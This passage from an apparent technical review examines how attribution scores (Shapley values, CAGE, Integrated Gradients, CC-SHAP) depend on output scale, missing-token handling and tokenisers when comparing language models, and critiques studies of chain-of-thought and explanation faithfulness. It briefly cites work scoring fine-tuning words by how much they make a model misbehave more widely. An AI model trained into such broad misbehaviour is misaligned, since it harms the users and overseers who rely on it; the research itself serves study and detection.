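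For example, suppose the shares for "Buenos" are 0.2 for "capital" and 0.8 for "Argentina", and the shares for "Aires" are 0.05 for "capital", 0.05 for "Argentina" and 0.90 for "Buenos". CAGE divides the 0.90 in proportion to the shares for "Buenos", adding 0.18 to "capital" and 0.72 to "Argentina". Their final scores for "Aires" are 0.23 and 0.77, although their direct scores were equal.

For a longer text, let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $j$ for token $i$, with a row of zeros for each prompt token. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and higher powers cover longer paths. The total over all paths is

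$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because tokens depend only on earlier ones. To explain several output tokens together, CAGE adds their rows of $Y$. The prompt's scores in each of these rows sum to 1, so every output token has equal weight, as in the mean of the shares.

This calculation assumes that influence is passed on in fixed proportions. Suppose a model writes "Anna has 12 apples" and later uses only the 12. The number and the word "apples" may have come from different sentences of the prompt, but at the sentence level CAGE credits both sentences as if the later step had used the whole statement. Walker and Ewetz present the method as a simplified way to trace influence and don't claim that it reproduces the model's internal computation. The method also always assigns all the attribution to the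 prompt, so it can't show that an answer came mostly from knowledge in the model's weights.

They tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods. For comparison, they added up only the direct scores on the prompt. One test used arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They counted a real sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest improvement was from 0.196 to 0.458 of the real sentences. With Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B, coverage fell from 0.160 to 0.151.

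This measure rewards an even division among the real sentences, which is correct only if they mattered about equally. The deletion tests don't need that assumption. Walker and Ewetz removed the prompt's sentences in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, but the average improvements were smaller, at 16% for the arithmetic problems and 11% for the other two datasets.

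They also tested the method with parts removed, on 100 multi-step questions. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better. "Attention × IG" multiplies attention weights by Integrated Gradients scores.

| Model and attribution method | Direct scores only | CAGE without division into shares | Full CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, sentence removal | 0.241 | 0.212 | 0.186 |
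| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.364 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| Qwen 3 14B, sentence removal | 0.179 | 0.183 | 0.139 |
| Qwen 3 14B, attention × IG | 0.335 | 0.332 | 0.332 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that dividing scores into shares is essential. The results for sentence removal support them, and on the 14B model the whole improvement depends on that step. But with attention × IG, the division made no difference on one model and made the results slightly worse on the other. Raw scores above 1 can grow each time they are multiplied along a path, and in one of their examples the resulting values swamped the sentences they wanted to explain. Using shares prevents this growth because a share can't exceed 1.

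### From token scores to sentence scores

Readers of a long document usually want to know which sentences mattered. Adding the token scores within each sentence gives sentence scores that still sum to the total change, but it favours long sentences, because their extra tokens add both real effects and noise. Walker and Ewetz instead average the scores over every pair of a token in the input sentence and a token in the output sentence.

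The mean has the opposite bias. Suppose a sentence of 4 tokens has a score of 0.05 for each, and a sentence of 20 tokens has a score of 0.30 for one token and zero for the rest. The sums are 0.20 and 0.30, which puts the long sentence first. The means are 0.05 and 0.015, which puts the short one first. If the long sentence contains the one number that the answer needed, the mean obscures this by averaging that token's score with 19 zeros. The sum is better for finding evidence, and the mean is better for measuring how densely a passage was used.

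A perturbation method can avoid this choice by removing or revealing each sentence as a unit, as Walker and Ewetz do for sentence removal. With Shapley values, a sentence's score generally differs from the sum of its token scores. In the earlier example with input tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, the probability scores were 0.177 for *a* and a total of 0.764 for *b* and *c*. If *b* and *c* form one sentence and always appear together, their joint score rises to 0.895 and *a*'s score falls to 0.045. Much of *a*'s original score came from cases where only one of *b* and *c* was present, and these no longer occur.

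MExGen mixes the two levels to save computation. It scores whole sentences first, splits the few with the highest scores into phrases or words, and then scores the new set of units. This gives detail where it is likely to matter without running the model separately for every word in the document. But the final list may include both a single word and an unsplit sentence of thirty words, and their scores depend on where the method split the text. To compare two sentences, an analyst should score both as whole units.

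## Comparing scores between models

Two models given the same prompt can differ in how confident they are, how they respond to missing words, what they answer and how they split the text into tokens. Each of these differences changes the attribution scores, even if both models use the prompt in the same way.

### Confidence

The simplest way for two models to differ in confidence is through a temperature $T$, a positive number that divides all of a model's logits before the softmax. A temperature below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme and one above 1 makes them more even, but neither changes which output is most probable.

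Dividing every logit by $T$ also divides the difference between any two logits by $T$, whichever input tokens are present. Shapley values are linear in the value function, so all the scores for a logit difference are also divided by $T$ and their shares stay the same.

Probability scores have no such common factor. Suppose a model has to answer "Yes" or "No". With two words removed from the question, the logit of "Yes" is 6 below the logit of "No". Restoring one word raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No" by 5, and restoring the other raises it by 2, whichever is restored first.

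| Temperature | Logit-difference scores | Probability scores | Shares of the probability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 and 1 | 0.42 and 0.16 | 0.72 and 0.28 |
| 1 | 5 and 2 | 0.49 and 0.24 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 10 and 4 | 0.50 and 0.38 | 0.57 and 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 20 and 8 | 0.50 and 0.48 | 0.51 and 0.49 |

The two words' shares of the logit-difference scores are 0.71 and 0.29 in every row. At the lowest temperature, the model is almost certain of "No" unless both words are present. The two words therefore look equally necessary on the probability scale, although the first supplies two and a half times as much evidence as the second. Someone who compared the probability shares of a cautious model and a confident one could wrongly conclude that the confident model relied more on the second word.

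With only two possible outputs, log-odds equal the logit difference and so have the same advantage, but with more outputs they lose it. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the first token's log-odds are 0.69. A temperature of 2 lowers them to 0.03, not to half of 0.69.

Two real models may differ by more than a single temperature. One may be more confident than the other about medicine but less confident about history, and using shares of logit differences doesn't correct for that.

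### Missing words

Two models can also react differently to the masks, blanks or deletions that stand for absent tokens. BERT learned to fill in masked tokens during training, whereas most generative models were trained without masks. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies the resulting distortion, called missingness bias. In one example, an image classifier correctly detected a brain tumour, but changed its answer to "healthy" when the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible.

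They measure the bias by comparing how often a model gives each answer for intact inputs and for randomly masked ones, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero if the frequencies match. The bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input that is missing. Their language tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two sets of medical questions, with the string "UNKWORDS" in place of each masked word. Even after fine-tuning on masked questions, the divergence was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. In their image and tabular models, the divergence was at most 0.03 after fine-tuning on masked inputs.

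Missingness bias can give nonzero scores to tokens that don't matter. Suppose each masked token lowers the log-odds of the output by 0.5, whichever token the mask replaces. Revealing any token then restores 0.5, so every Shapley value is 0.5 higher. If one of ten input tokens adds 4 and the other nine add nothing, the scores become 4.5 for that token and 0.5 for each of the others. The important token's share of the total score falls from 1 to 0.5. In a second model that used the text in the same way but had no missingness bias, the token's share would still be 1.

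Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a linear layer that adjusts the logits for masked inputs so that the model's answers match those it gives to the intact inputs. On one tabular dataset, MCal reduced the divergence from 0.10 to 0.00002. Adjusting the temperature had no effect there because it can't change which answer is most probable. MCal worked better with a separate correction for each fraction of missing input.

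However, MCal fits each model to that model's own answers. If every word is masked, the input contains almost no evidence, so the best correction is to predict each answer as often as the model normally gives it. Two models that normally give answers at different rates would still have different base values. The layer also has about $m^2$ weights for $m$ possible outputs, or 40 billion for a vocabulary of 200,000. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many outputs.

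Gradient methods do not use masks, but they do not remove every difference of this kind. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) finds that gradient attributions can systematically favour particular words or positions in the text. Transformers differ in these biases, and a newer model is not necessarily less biased.

### Averaging over replacements

A different solution is to replace the token with other tokens that could plausibly stand in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of input token $i$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

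$$A_i = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_u q(u)\,p(y \mid x_{i \to u})}$$

Here $x_{i \to u}$ is the prompt with vocabulary token $u$ in position $i$, and $q(u)$ is the probability of $u$ in that position given the rest of the prompt. The score is positive if the actual token makes the response more probable than the replacements do on average, and negative if it makes the response less probable.

A generative model predicts only the next token, so it doesn't directly supply $q$, which also depends on the text after position $i$. Shilpika and colleagues compute $q$ with Bayes' rule. For each candidate token, they multiply its probability given the earlier text by the probability that the rest of the prompt follows it, then rescale the products to sum to 1.

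Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the response is "Paris", and only "France", "Spain" and "Italy" can fill the country's place. Two models both give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "France", 0.02 after "Spain" and 0.01 after "Italy". They differ only in $q$:

| | $q$ for "France", "Spain", "Italy" | Average probability of "Paris" | Score of "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.458 | 0.68 |
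| Second model | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.104 | 2.16 |

The models answer every version of the prompt identically, yet "France" scores three times as high in the second model because that model gave "France" a lower probability in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues present the method's lack of user-chosen settings as an advantage, but it is also a weakness for comparing models, because each model supplies its own weights. If the same list of replacements and the same weights were used for both models, "France" would have the same score in each.

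The actual token is one of the terms in the average, which puts an upper limit on its score:

$$A_i \le -\log q(x_i)$$

A token that the model can easily predict from the rest of the prompt therefore can't have a high score, even if the response depends heavily on it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 200,000, the full sum needs four million runs of the model. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that limiting the sum to the most probable replacements could reduce the number of runs.

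The method was compared with five others on six models, using four tests of whether the scores match the model's behaviour. In most cases it did better than the others or came close. The deletion test replaced the highest-scoring tokens and recorded the drop in the log-probability of a fixed response. This measure is close to the method's own definition of the score, so the test may have favoured the method.

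### Each model's own answer, or one fixed answer

Shilpika and colleagues applied their score to eight small models, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts, scoring each model on its own response. One prompt was "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" Of the five models whose scores they show side by side, only Llama 3.2 1B avoided an incorrect answer, and GPT-Neo produced only blank spaces when it always chose the most probable token. The score for "Einstein" therefore measures support for blank spaces in GPT-Neo and for a sensible reply in Llama 3.2 1B.

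Shilpika and colleagues also calculated the entropy of $q$, which is low if few replacements are plausible. Tokens with scores near zero usually had low entropy, but less so in the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. They interpret this as a sign that these models had not fully learned the distribution of their training text, since a prompt token that is hard to guess and has no effect on the response is noise.

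The upper limit on the score explains part of the usual pattern, because an easily guessed token can't score far above zero. It doesn't explain why the older models differ. A meaningless response could explain that difference, because most prompt tokens would have little effect on a row of blanks, whether or not they were easy to guess. Testing all eight models on the same response would distinguish between these explanations.

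Scoring each model's own answer is the right way to find out why that model gave it. But if the answers differ, the scores divide different quantities among the input tokens. Scoring the same fixed output under each model removes this difference and shows how much each input token raises the probability of that output under each model.

Scoring the same output under both models doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the text may suit one model's style better. Suppose one model answers "Lima" and another "The capital of Peru is Lima", and the analyst scores "Lima" under both. The word "Peru" in the prompt might raise the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.90 in the first model and from 0.0001 to 0.01 in the second, which rarely starts with the name. On the probability scale, "Peru" scores 0.80 in the first model and 0.01 in the second. On the log-probability scale, it scores 2.2 and 4.6.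 Neither comparison shows which model relied more on "Peru" to find the city. Scoring both answers under both models helps, because a difference that appears for both answers is unlikely to come from the style of one of them.

The answer options in multiple-choice questions are fixed outputs that no model wrote. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 such questions from six benchmarks to compare 239 open-weight models. It attributed the log-probability of every answer option, including the wrong ones, by multiplying each token's embedding by the corresponding gradient. This method treats all the models alike, but it skips any reasoning that a model would normally write before answering.

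Wang and colleagues condensed each model's scores into one list of numbers. A classifier then used the differences between two models' lists to predict whether the models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the best alternative, which used the geometry of document embeddings, and 72% for a method based on log-likelihoods. The data contained only 135 pairs of models, with a fifth used for testing, so the lead over the best alternative is one or two pairs per test. The result suggests that the scores contain information about a model's origins, but it doesn't show that this information concerns which words the model relies on, because differences in confidence also change the scores.

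### Words cut into different pieces

Different tokenisers can divide the same word into different numbers of tokens. Suppose an output requires two words, so the value function is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. If the words are added one at a time, the second raises the value from 0 to 1 and receives all the credit. Each word is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

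Suppose a second model needs the same two words, but its tokeniser splits one of them into two pieces, both of which must be present. The last of the three tokens to be added receives the credit, so each token has a Shapley value of 1/3. The split word therefore gets a total of 2/3, and the other word gets 1/3. If the word were split into four pieces, it would get 4/5.

Splitting can also reduce a word's credit. If either of two words is enough for the output, each still receives 1/2 when neither is split. If one is split and both of its pieces are needed, both pieces come before the other word in only a third of the orders. The pieces then receive 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, and the other word receives 2/3. A split word's total credit stays the same only in simpler cases, such as when its effect doesn't depend on the other word.

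Treating the word as one unit, so that its pieces always appear and disappear together, restores the score of 1/2 in both examples. Adding up the pieces' scores afterwards doesn't, because those scores include cases where only half of the word was present. Using whole words matters even more for one-token removal. If both words are necessary, removing either piece of the split word lowers the value by 1, so the pieces' scores sum to 2, while removing the whole word lowers the value by 1.

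Grouping inputs beforehand doesn't help with Integrated Gradients. The method moves all inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, so a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores. If the output is the product of three inputs that each go from 0 to 1, each input receives 1/3, and any two receive 2/3 in total whether the analyst groups them first or adds their scores afterward.

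In the prompts used by Shilpika and colleagues, GPT-Neo splits the label "Sentence" into two tokens and gives it a lower score than the models that keep it whole. The score's upper limit probably explains this, since either piece is easier to guess when the other is in place.

To align scores from many tokenisers, Wang and colleagues spread each token's score evenly over its characters and then added up the character scores in each word. This gives every model the same list of words, but the way a tokeniser splits a word still affects the word's score, because each piece was scored separately. Spreading scores evenly can also be wrong. If a tokeniser treats "New York" as one token with a score of 0.80, "New" and "York" receive 0.40 each (the space counts towards "New"), even if "York" had nearly all the influence on the output.

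Spaces cause a smaller error. Wang and colleagues assign each space to the word before it, but many tokenisers attach it to the token after it. The token " a" has two characters including its space, so half of its score would go to the preceding word. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that spreading scores evenly may lose detail within words, and that code, multilingual text and languages without spaces may need other methods.

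Token scores aligned to words can agree well between model families. *TAME* (2026) scores words in fine-tuning data by how much they contribute to making a model misbehave more widely. It reports a correlation of 0.72 between the scores from a Llama model and a Qwen model over 256,000 positions. This is only indirect evidence about prompt attributions, because the words came from training data rather than a prompt.

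### Tokenisers and averages over the output

Tokenisers also affect any score divided by the number of output tokens. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Taylor and McCoy found that Mixtral's tokeniser produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's, while those of Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek produced 2% to 6% more. They studied perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and is calculated from the average log-probability per token. Using Llama 3's token count for every model raised Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99.

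The same conversion works for attribution. Suppose a word in the prompt adds 2 to the log-probability of a fixed answer in both models, and the answer has five tokens in one model and eight in the other, so the scores per token are 0.40 and 0.25. Multiplying the second score by 8/5 gives 0.40, the same as the first.

It is simpler to divide the score by a length that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the number of characters. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) repeats a principle from earlier work on perplexity, that models with different tokenisers can be compared on any measure whose denominator doesn't depend on how they split the text. If the answer has 20 characters, the word's score is 0.10 per character in both models.

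### Spread and the number of inputs

Tokenisers also change the spread, the entropy of the shares. For $n$ input tokens with non-negative shares $s_i$,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \ln s_i \le \ln n$$

The spread over $n$ tokens is largest, at $\ln n$, when all the shares are equal. According to *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), Llama 3.2 uses 1.24 tokens per word in English and 1.60 to 1.71 in Portuguese, French and Spanish. A 100-word prompt would therefore have about 124 tokens in English and up to 171 in the other languages, so the maximum spread would be 4.82 in English and up to 5.14 in the others.

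Dividing $H$ by $\ln n$ gives every prompt a maximum of 1, but it doesn't make all values comparable. If three words share all the attribution equally, $H$ is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The rescaled spread is then 0.48 with ten input words and 0.24 with a hundred, although the attribution falls on the same three words. Here $e^H$, the number of equally important inputs that would produce the same spread, is more informative because it equals 3 in both cases.

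Neither calculation corrects for words being split into several tokens. If a tokeniser cuts each of the ten words in half and the halves share the credit equally, $e^H$ rises from 3 to 6 and the rescaled spread from 0.48 to 0.60. When two models are given the same text, scoring whole words is better because $n$ is then the same for both and the spread needs no rescaling.

### What the Shapley axioms allow

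Even if two models share the same words, output and treatment of missing text, it isn't obvious which of their scores are comparable. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, examine this for language models that read financial text. They use Shapley values, replacing absent phrases with neutral baseline wording, and state two axioms for comparing models.

The first concerns the same feature, such as a word or phrase, in two models. If the feature adds at least as much to the first model's output as to the second's, whichever other features are present, its score must be at least as high in the first model as in the second. This is essentially Lundberg and Lee's consistency property, which Shapley values satisfy.

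One of Chen and Guo's examples includes enough figures to check the condition. They used a classifier to assign a company description to an industry, with and without the words "AI" and "lending". Adding "AI" raised the probability of "technology" by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it. It lowered the probability of "finance" by 0.13 without "lending" and by 0.49 with it. The change for "technology" is larger in both contexts, and "AI" also has a higher score for "technology" (0.55) than for "finance" (−0.31).

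The two "models" in this example are two outputs of one classifier. In another example, Chen and Guo compare the word "earnings" in two sentences about different companies. The word scores 0.36 in the Amazon sentence and 0.61 in the Coca-Cola sentence, but one model, FinBERT, rated both sentences on the same sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Both examples illustrate the axiom, but neither tests it on separately trained models, whose outputs may not share a unit.

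The axiom assumes that both models' scores use the same unit, and changing that unit can reverse which score is higher. Suppose a word raises an output's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.60 in another, and no other feature affects the output. The word scores higher in the second model on the probability scale (0.10 against 0.04) but higher in the first on the log-probability scale (1.61 against 0.18). Shapley values satisfy the axiom on both scales, so the axiom doesn't determine which model the word affected more.

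Scores from two models may not be comparable even when both models use the same kind of output scale. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained two small classifiers to detect sentiment from GPT-2's internal features. They attributed the log-odds of one and the corresponding logit of the other, but describe the two scales as not directly comparable. Instead, they compared feature rankings with measured effects separately for each classifier.

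Chen and Guo's second axiom concerns different features in different models, such as "gross margin" in a model for Amazon and "earnings" in a model for Tesla. It would require "gross margin" to score at least as high in the first model as "earnings" does in the second if it has at least as large an effect when the other phrase is absent. Shapley values don't satisfy this axiom, as these invented outputs show:

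| Phrases present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "gross margin" | 0.3 | 0 |
| "earnings" | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| both | 0.3 | 0.9 |

"Gross margin" adds 0.3 on its own in the first model, and "earnings" adds 0.2 on its own in the second, so the condition holds. But in the first model, "gross margin" adds nothing once "earnings" is present, so its score is 0.15. In the second model, "earnings" adds 0.9 once "gross margin" is present, so its score is 0.55.

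When two phrases are the only features, their individual effects determine which one scores higher within a single model, because the value with both phrases present is part of both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Two models can have different values with both phrases present, so these values may not cancel when scores are compared between models.

Chen and Guo conclude that comparisons between models should keep to the same feature. Their proof supports a narrower conclusion, because the second axiom's condition covers only contexts without the other phrase, while the first axiom's condition covers every context. If "gross margin" also added at least as much in the first model when "earnings" was present as "earnings" added in the second when "gross margin" was present, then "gross margin" would have to score at least as high as "earnings". Different features can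 therefore be compared in principle, but this requires their effects in every context and a shared unit.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as the same feature. Chen and Guo had GPT-5.2 rate the risks in the annual reports of two banks from 0 to 10, and divided the ratings among the reports' headings. Both banks' ratings averaged 10. Under the banks' own headings, credit risk scored 4.04 for Silicon Valley Bank and 2.16 for Wells Fargo. When Chen and Guo sorted both reports under common headings, the scores were 4.10 and 3.18, and the gap between the banks fell from 1.88 to 0.92. This was mainly because some of Wells Fargo's mortgage risks now counted as credit risks.

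## How these choices affect the findings of published studies

Most studies that compare attribution scores use one output scale and one way of rescaling. A few also report results under another choice, which tests whether their findings depend on the choice. For the other studies, a calculation with invented numbers can show that a different choice might change the finding, but not whether it would.

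### Spread in a chain of thought

The 2023 blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* examines whether language models rely on their chain of thought, the steps they write before an answer. GPT-4 and older models first worked through school arithmetic problems. One number in the written steps was then changed by up to 3, everything after it was deleted, and the model continued from there. A model that strictly followed its written steps would carry the error through to the answer. But GPT-4 still gave the right answer to 68% of the problems it had solved before the change, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's figure was 65% even for problems it could not solve without writing out the steps.

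The author then used Shapley values to estimate how much each number in a worked solution depended on the numbers before it. The value function was the log-probability of the number being explained, with underscores replacing the absent numbers. He converted the scores to clamped shares and averaged the entropy of those shares over the solution.

| Model | Mean spread (nats) | Equally weighted inputs |
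|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 0.796 | 2.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.967 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.133 | 3.1 |

The author observes that attribution is more spread out in the more capable models, at least in this sample. The sample is a single worked solution, so the figures don't show how much the spread varies between problems. He seems to have scored the same text under all three models. If so, differences between the models' answers can't explain the result.

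Differences in confidence could explain the increase in spread between text-davinci-001 and GPT-4. Suppose the next number has only two possible values, and the log-odds of the right one are −1 when four earlier numbers are blank. One of the four adds 8 to the log-odds and the others add 1.5 each. At a temperature of 5, the log-probability shares are spread as widely as they would be over 2.9 equally weighted inputs. Lowering the temperature to 1 makes the model more confident and raises that figure to 3.9, because any one of the four numbers now makes the right answer fairly likely by itself, so the credit is divided more evenly. This increase is about as large as the one between the two models, although the evidence is the same. However, a fivefold difference in temperature is large, and the post doesn't report how confident the models were, so this explanation is only a possibility.

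The underscores may also have affected the models differently. The author warns that underscores make the text unlike what a model normally reads. The clamping probably matters less, since he found few negative values.

One commenter objected that Shapley values assume the inputs can arrive in any order, while order matters in language. The calculation keeps the numbers in their places in the text and varies only the order in which they are revealed. But it includes cases that never occur when a model writes, such as a result that is visible while the numbers it was computed from are blank. Suppose a solution contains 23, 20 and 3, and then repeats the 3. A model could predict the second 3 by copying the first or by subtracting 20 from 23. Shapley values give the first 3 two thirds of the credit and the other two numbers a sixth each, a spread equivalent to 2.4 inputs. If the numbers are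 revealed only in reading order, 20 receives all the credit and the spread is a single input, because the answer is already certain before the first 3 is revealed.

Another commenter objected to averaging over copied and calculated numbers together. Copying takes a model very little computation, so it is less worrying if a copied number doesn't depend on the place it seems to come from. The commenter suggested looking only at the results of arithmetic, or replacing a number and all its later repetitions with a variable such as X. The second suggestion would also avoid splitting attribution among copies of the same number. If GPT-4 drew on more of the copies than text-davinci-001 did, its attribution would be more spread out even if it used no additional facts. The post doesn't report separate figures for copied and calculated numbers.

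### Answers and their explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank used CC-SHAP to compare 11 open-weight models on five tasks, with 100 examples of each. The models were GPT-2 and the base and chat versions of two Llama 2 models, one Mistral model and two Falcon models. In one task, the model must say which of two sentences goes against common sense. The models explained their answers either after answering or in a chain of thought beforehand. A CC-SHAP score of 1 means the answer and the explanation have the same pattern of input shares, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

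Chat models usually scored higher than the base models from which they came. The table counts the comparisons in which they did.

| Models | Explanation after the answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Mistral | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Falcon | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Some of the differences were large. On causation questions, when the explanation came after the answer, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored −0.27 and the chat version scored 0.13. Model size had no clear effect, though Parcalabescu and Frank say they can't rule one out.

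Random errors in the shares pull the cosine similarity towards zero, and averaging over a longer explanation reduces those errors. Let $n_A$ and $n_E$ be the squared length of the error divided by that of the true pattern, for the answer and for the averaged explanation. If the errors are independent, then roughly

$$\text{measured similarity} \approx \frac{\text{true similarity}}{\sqrt{(1+n_A)(1+n_E)}}$$

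Suppose the true similarity is 0.40, $n_A$ is 1, and a single explanation token has a ratio of 9. Averaging over 10 tokens lowers $n_E$ to 0.9 and gives a measured similarity of 0.21. Averaging over 90 tokens lowers it to 0.1 and gives 0.27. A model could therefore score higher just by writing longer explanations. The published tables don't break the scores down by length.

Independent errors can't change the sign of the expected similarity, so they don't explain a rise from −0.27 to 0.13. The equal weighting of the explanation's tokens might. Suppose two input words have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for the answer, and the explanation consists of one token that names the reason and nine grammatical tokens:

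| Explanation token | Scores of the two input words | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | 0.48 and 0.12 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Each grammatical token | −0.004 and 0.006 | −0.4 and 0.6 |

The mean of the explanation's shares has a cosine similarity of −0.22 with the answer's shares, while the sum of the raw scores gives 0.99. The token that states the reason depends on the same words as the answer, but nine tokens that the input barely affected outweigh it in the mean. CC-SHAP's check for near-zero totals caught very few cases, so many tokens with small totals may have stayed in the averages. Nobody appears to have recomputed the comparison of chat and base models with a different weighting.

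The choice of output scale is also untested. Parcalabescu and Frank give the probability of the next word as an example of the value function, but their later paper on images describes CC-SHAP as tracing effects on the model's logits. If an input token raises all the logits by the same amount, both when the model answers and when it explains, the token's logit attribution scores rise in both cases. The similarity between the two sets of scores could then increase without any change in the model's predictions.

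The common-sense task was run three times with seven models to test whether the results depend on the particular explanation a model writes. The CC-SHAP scores, averaged over 100 examples, barely changed. This suggests that randomness in the generated text has little effect on the averages, but the scores for individual examples could still be noisy. All three runs also used the same weighting, so they don't show whether a different weighting would change the results.

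Parcalabescu and Frank also ran older tests that don't depend on attribution. These tests edit the input or the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. Mistral's chat model again did better overall, but the results for Llama 2 were inconsistent. The advantage of chat models is therefore better supported for Mistral than for Llama 2.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) applies CC-SHAP to models that classify emails. It replaces absent tokens with padding and rescales the two lists of shares again before comparing them. The second rescaling has no effect on cosine similarity, but the padding could affect the result because it changes the value function.

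### Text and images

Parcalabescu and Frank also studied four models with 7 billion parameters that read both text and images. They wanted to know whether such models rely on the image to different degrees when they answer a question and when they explain the answer. If $c_j$ is the mean signed share of input token $j$ over the output, the text's part of the attribution is

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |c_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |c_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |c_j|}$$

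The table gives the results for 100 examples from VQA, a set of questions about photographs.

| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

The text share was lower for explanations in all four models, but the difference ranged from 28 percentage points in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral to 2 in mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank say that the explanations' longer text doesn't cause this, because their method gives the text and the image similar numbers of input tokens. This controls for input length, but signed shares can still cancel more over an explanation's longer output.

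In LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, the ratio of text to image attribution fell from about 32 to about 2.2, a factor of 14.5. Averaging shares with random signs over $T$ output tokens shrinks them by a factor of about $\sqrt{T}$. Assuming a one-token answer, the explanation would need roughly 200 tokens to produce this fall, even if all the text's shares had random signs and all the image's shares kept the same sign. Output length alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Under the same extreme assumption, about 15 tokens would be enough to explain the fall in BakLLaVA, a factor of 3.9, and two or three would be enough for the smaller falls in the other two models.

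Noise from nearly certain tokens is a more plausible cause. If the text and the image have equal numbers of input tokens, random errors give each about half of the absolute total. If 60% of the explanation's tokens had only noise and the text share were 97% for the rest, the average text share would be 69%, as in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. The true proportion of noisy tokens would have to be higher, because averaging signed shares cancels some of the noise. Noise should also have lowered the text share in mPLUG-Owl3, but that share hardly changed, so the amount of noise would have to differ greatly between the models.

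A third possibility is that the text already written makes some of the question's words redundant. When a model explains an answer afterwards, the answer is fixed text that may have this effect. This can't be the whole cause, because the text share is about as low in a chain of thought, where the model hasn't yet answered. But earlier words in the chain of thought could have a similar effect.

The direction of the finding is consistent across datasets. On VALSE, a set of multiple-choice tests about captions, the average text share in LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was 96% for answers, 85% for explanations given after the answer, and 75% for chains of thought. In mPLUG-Owl3, the corresponding shares were 87%, 85% and 84%. But all of these figures use the same averaging method. Taking absolute values before averaging would show how much cancellation contributes to the differences, and leaving out nearly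 certain tokens would show how much noise contributes.

Parcalabescu and Frank also conclude that the models rely mainly on text when they answer. In another test, the models had to choose which of two captions described an image. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral chose correctly in all 100 examples, but its text share was 96%. It could hardly have done this without the image, unless the wrong captions were implausible on their own. A high text share evidently doesn't mean the image was unimportant to the choice.

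One likely reason is that the prompt's text makes the model answer with "A" or "B" in the first place, while the image only affects which of the two it gives. Attributing the difference between the logits of "A" and "B" would cancel the part of the text's effect that raises both logits equally. The text share might then be much lower, but no such result is available for these models.

They also report that most of the image-reading models are less self-consistent than the language models in their earlier study, but that comparison depends on the task. mPLUG-Owl3 scored 0.43 on VQA when it explained its answers afterwards, higher than any language model in the earlier tables, but averaged only 0.12 on VALSE. The two studies used different tasks and inputs, so their CC-SHAP scores are a weak basis for ranking the two kinds of model.

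### Cosine similarity and ranks

In their larger study of answers and explanations, Admoni and colleagues attributed the log-probability of the whole output. This gives little weight to explanation tokens that were nearly certain with or without the prompt, and so avoids the main problem with averaging shares. They compared the answer's scores with those of five explanations, using cosine similarity and rank correlation, and repeated the comparison with LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients. The table gives the average for Llama 3.1 8B first and Llama 3.2 3B second.

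| Questions | LIME, cosine | LIME, rank | Integrated Gradients, cosine | Integrated Gradients, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.082, 0.017 | 0.185, 0.223 | 0.017, 0.023 | 0.417, 0.387 |
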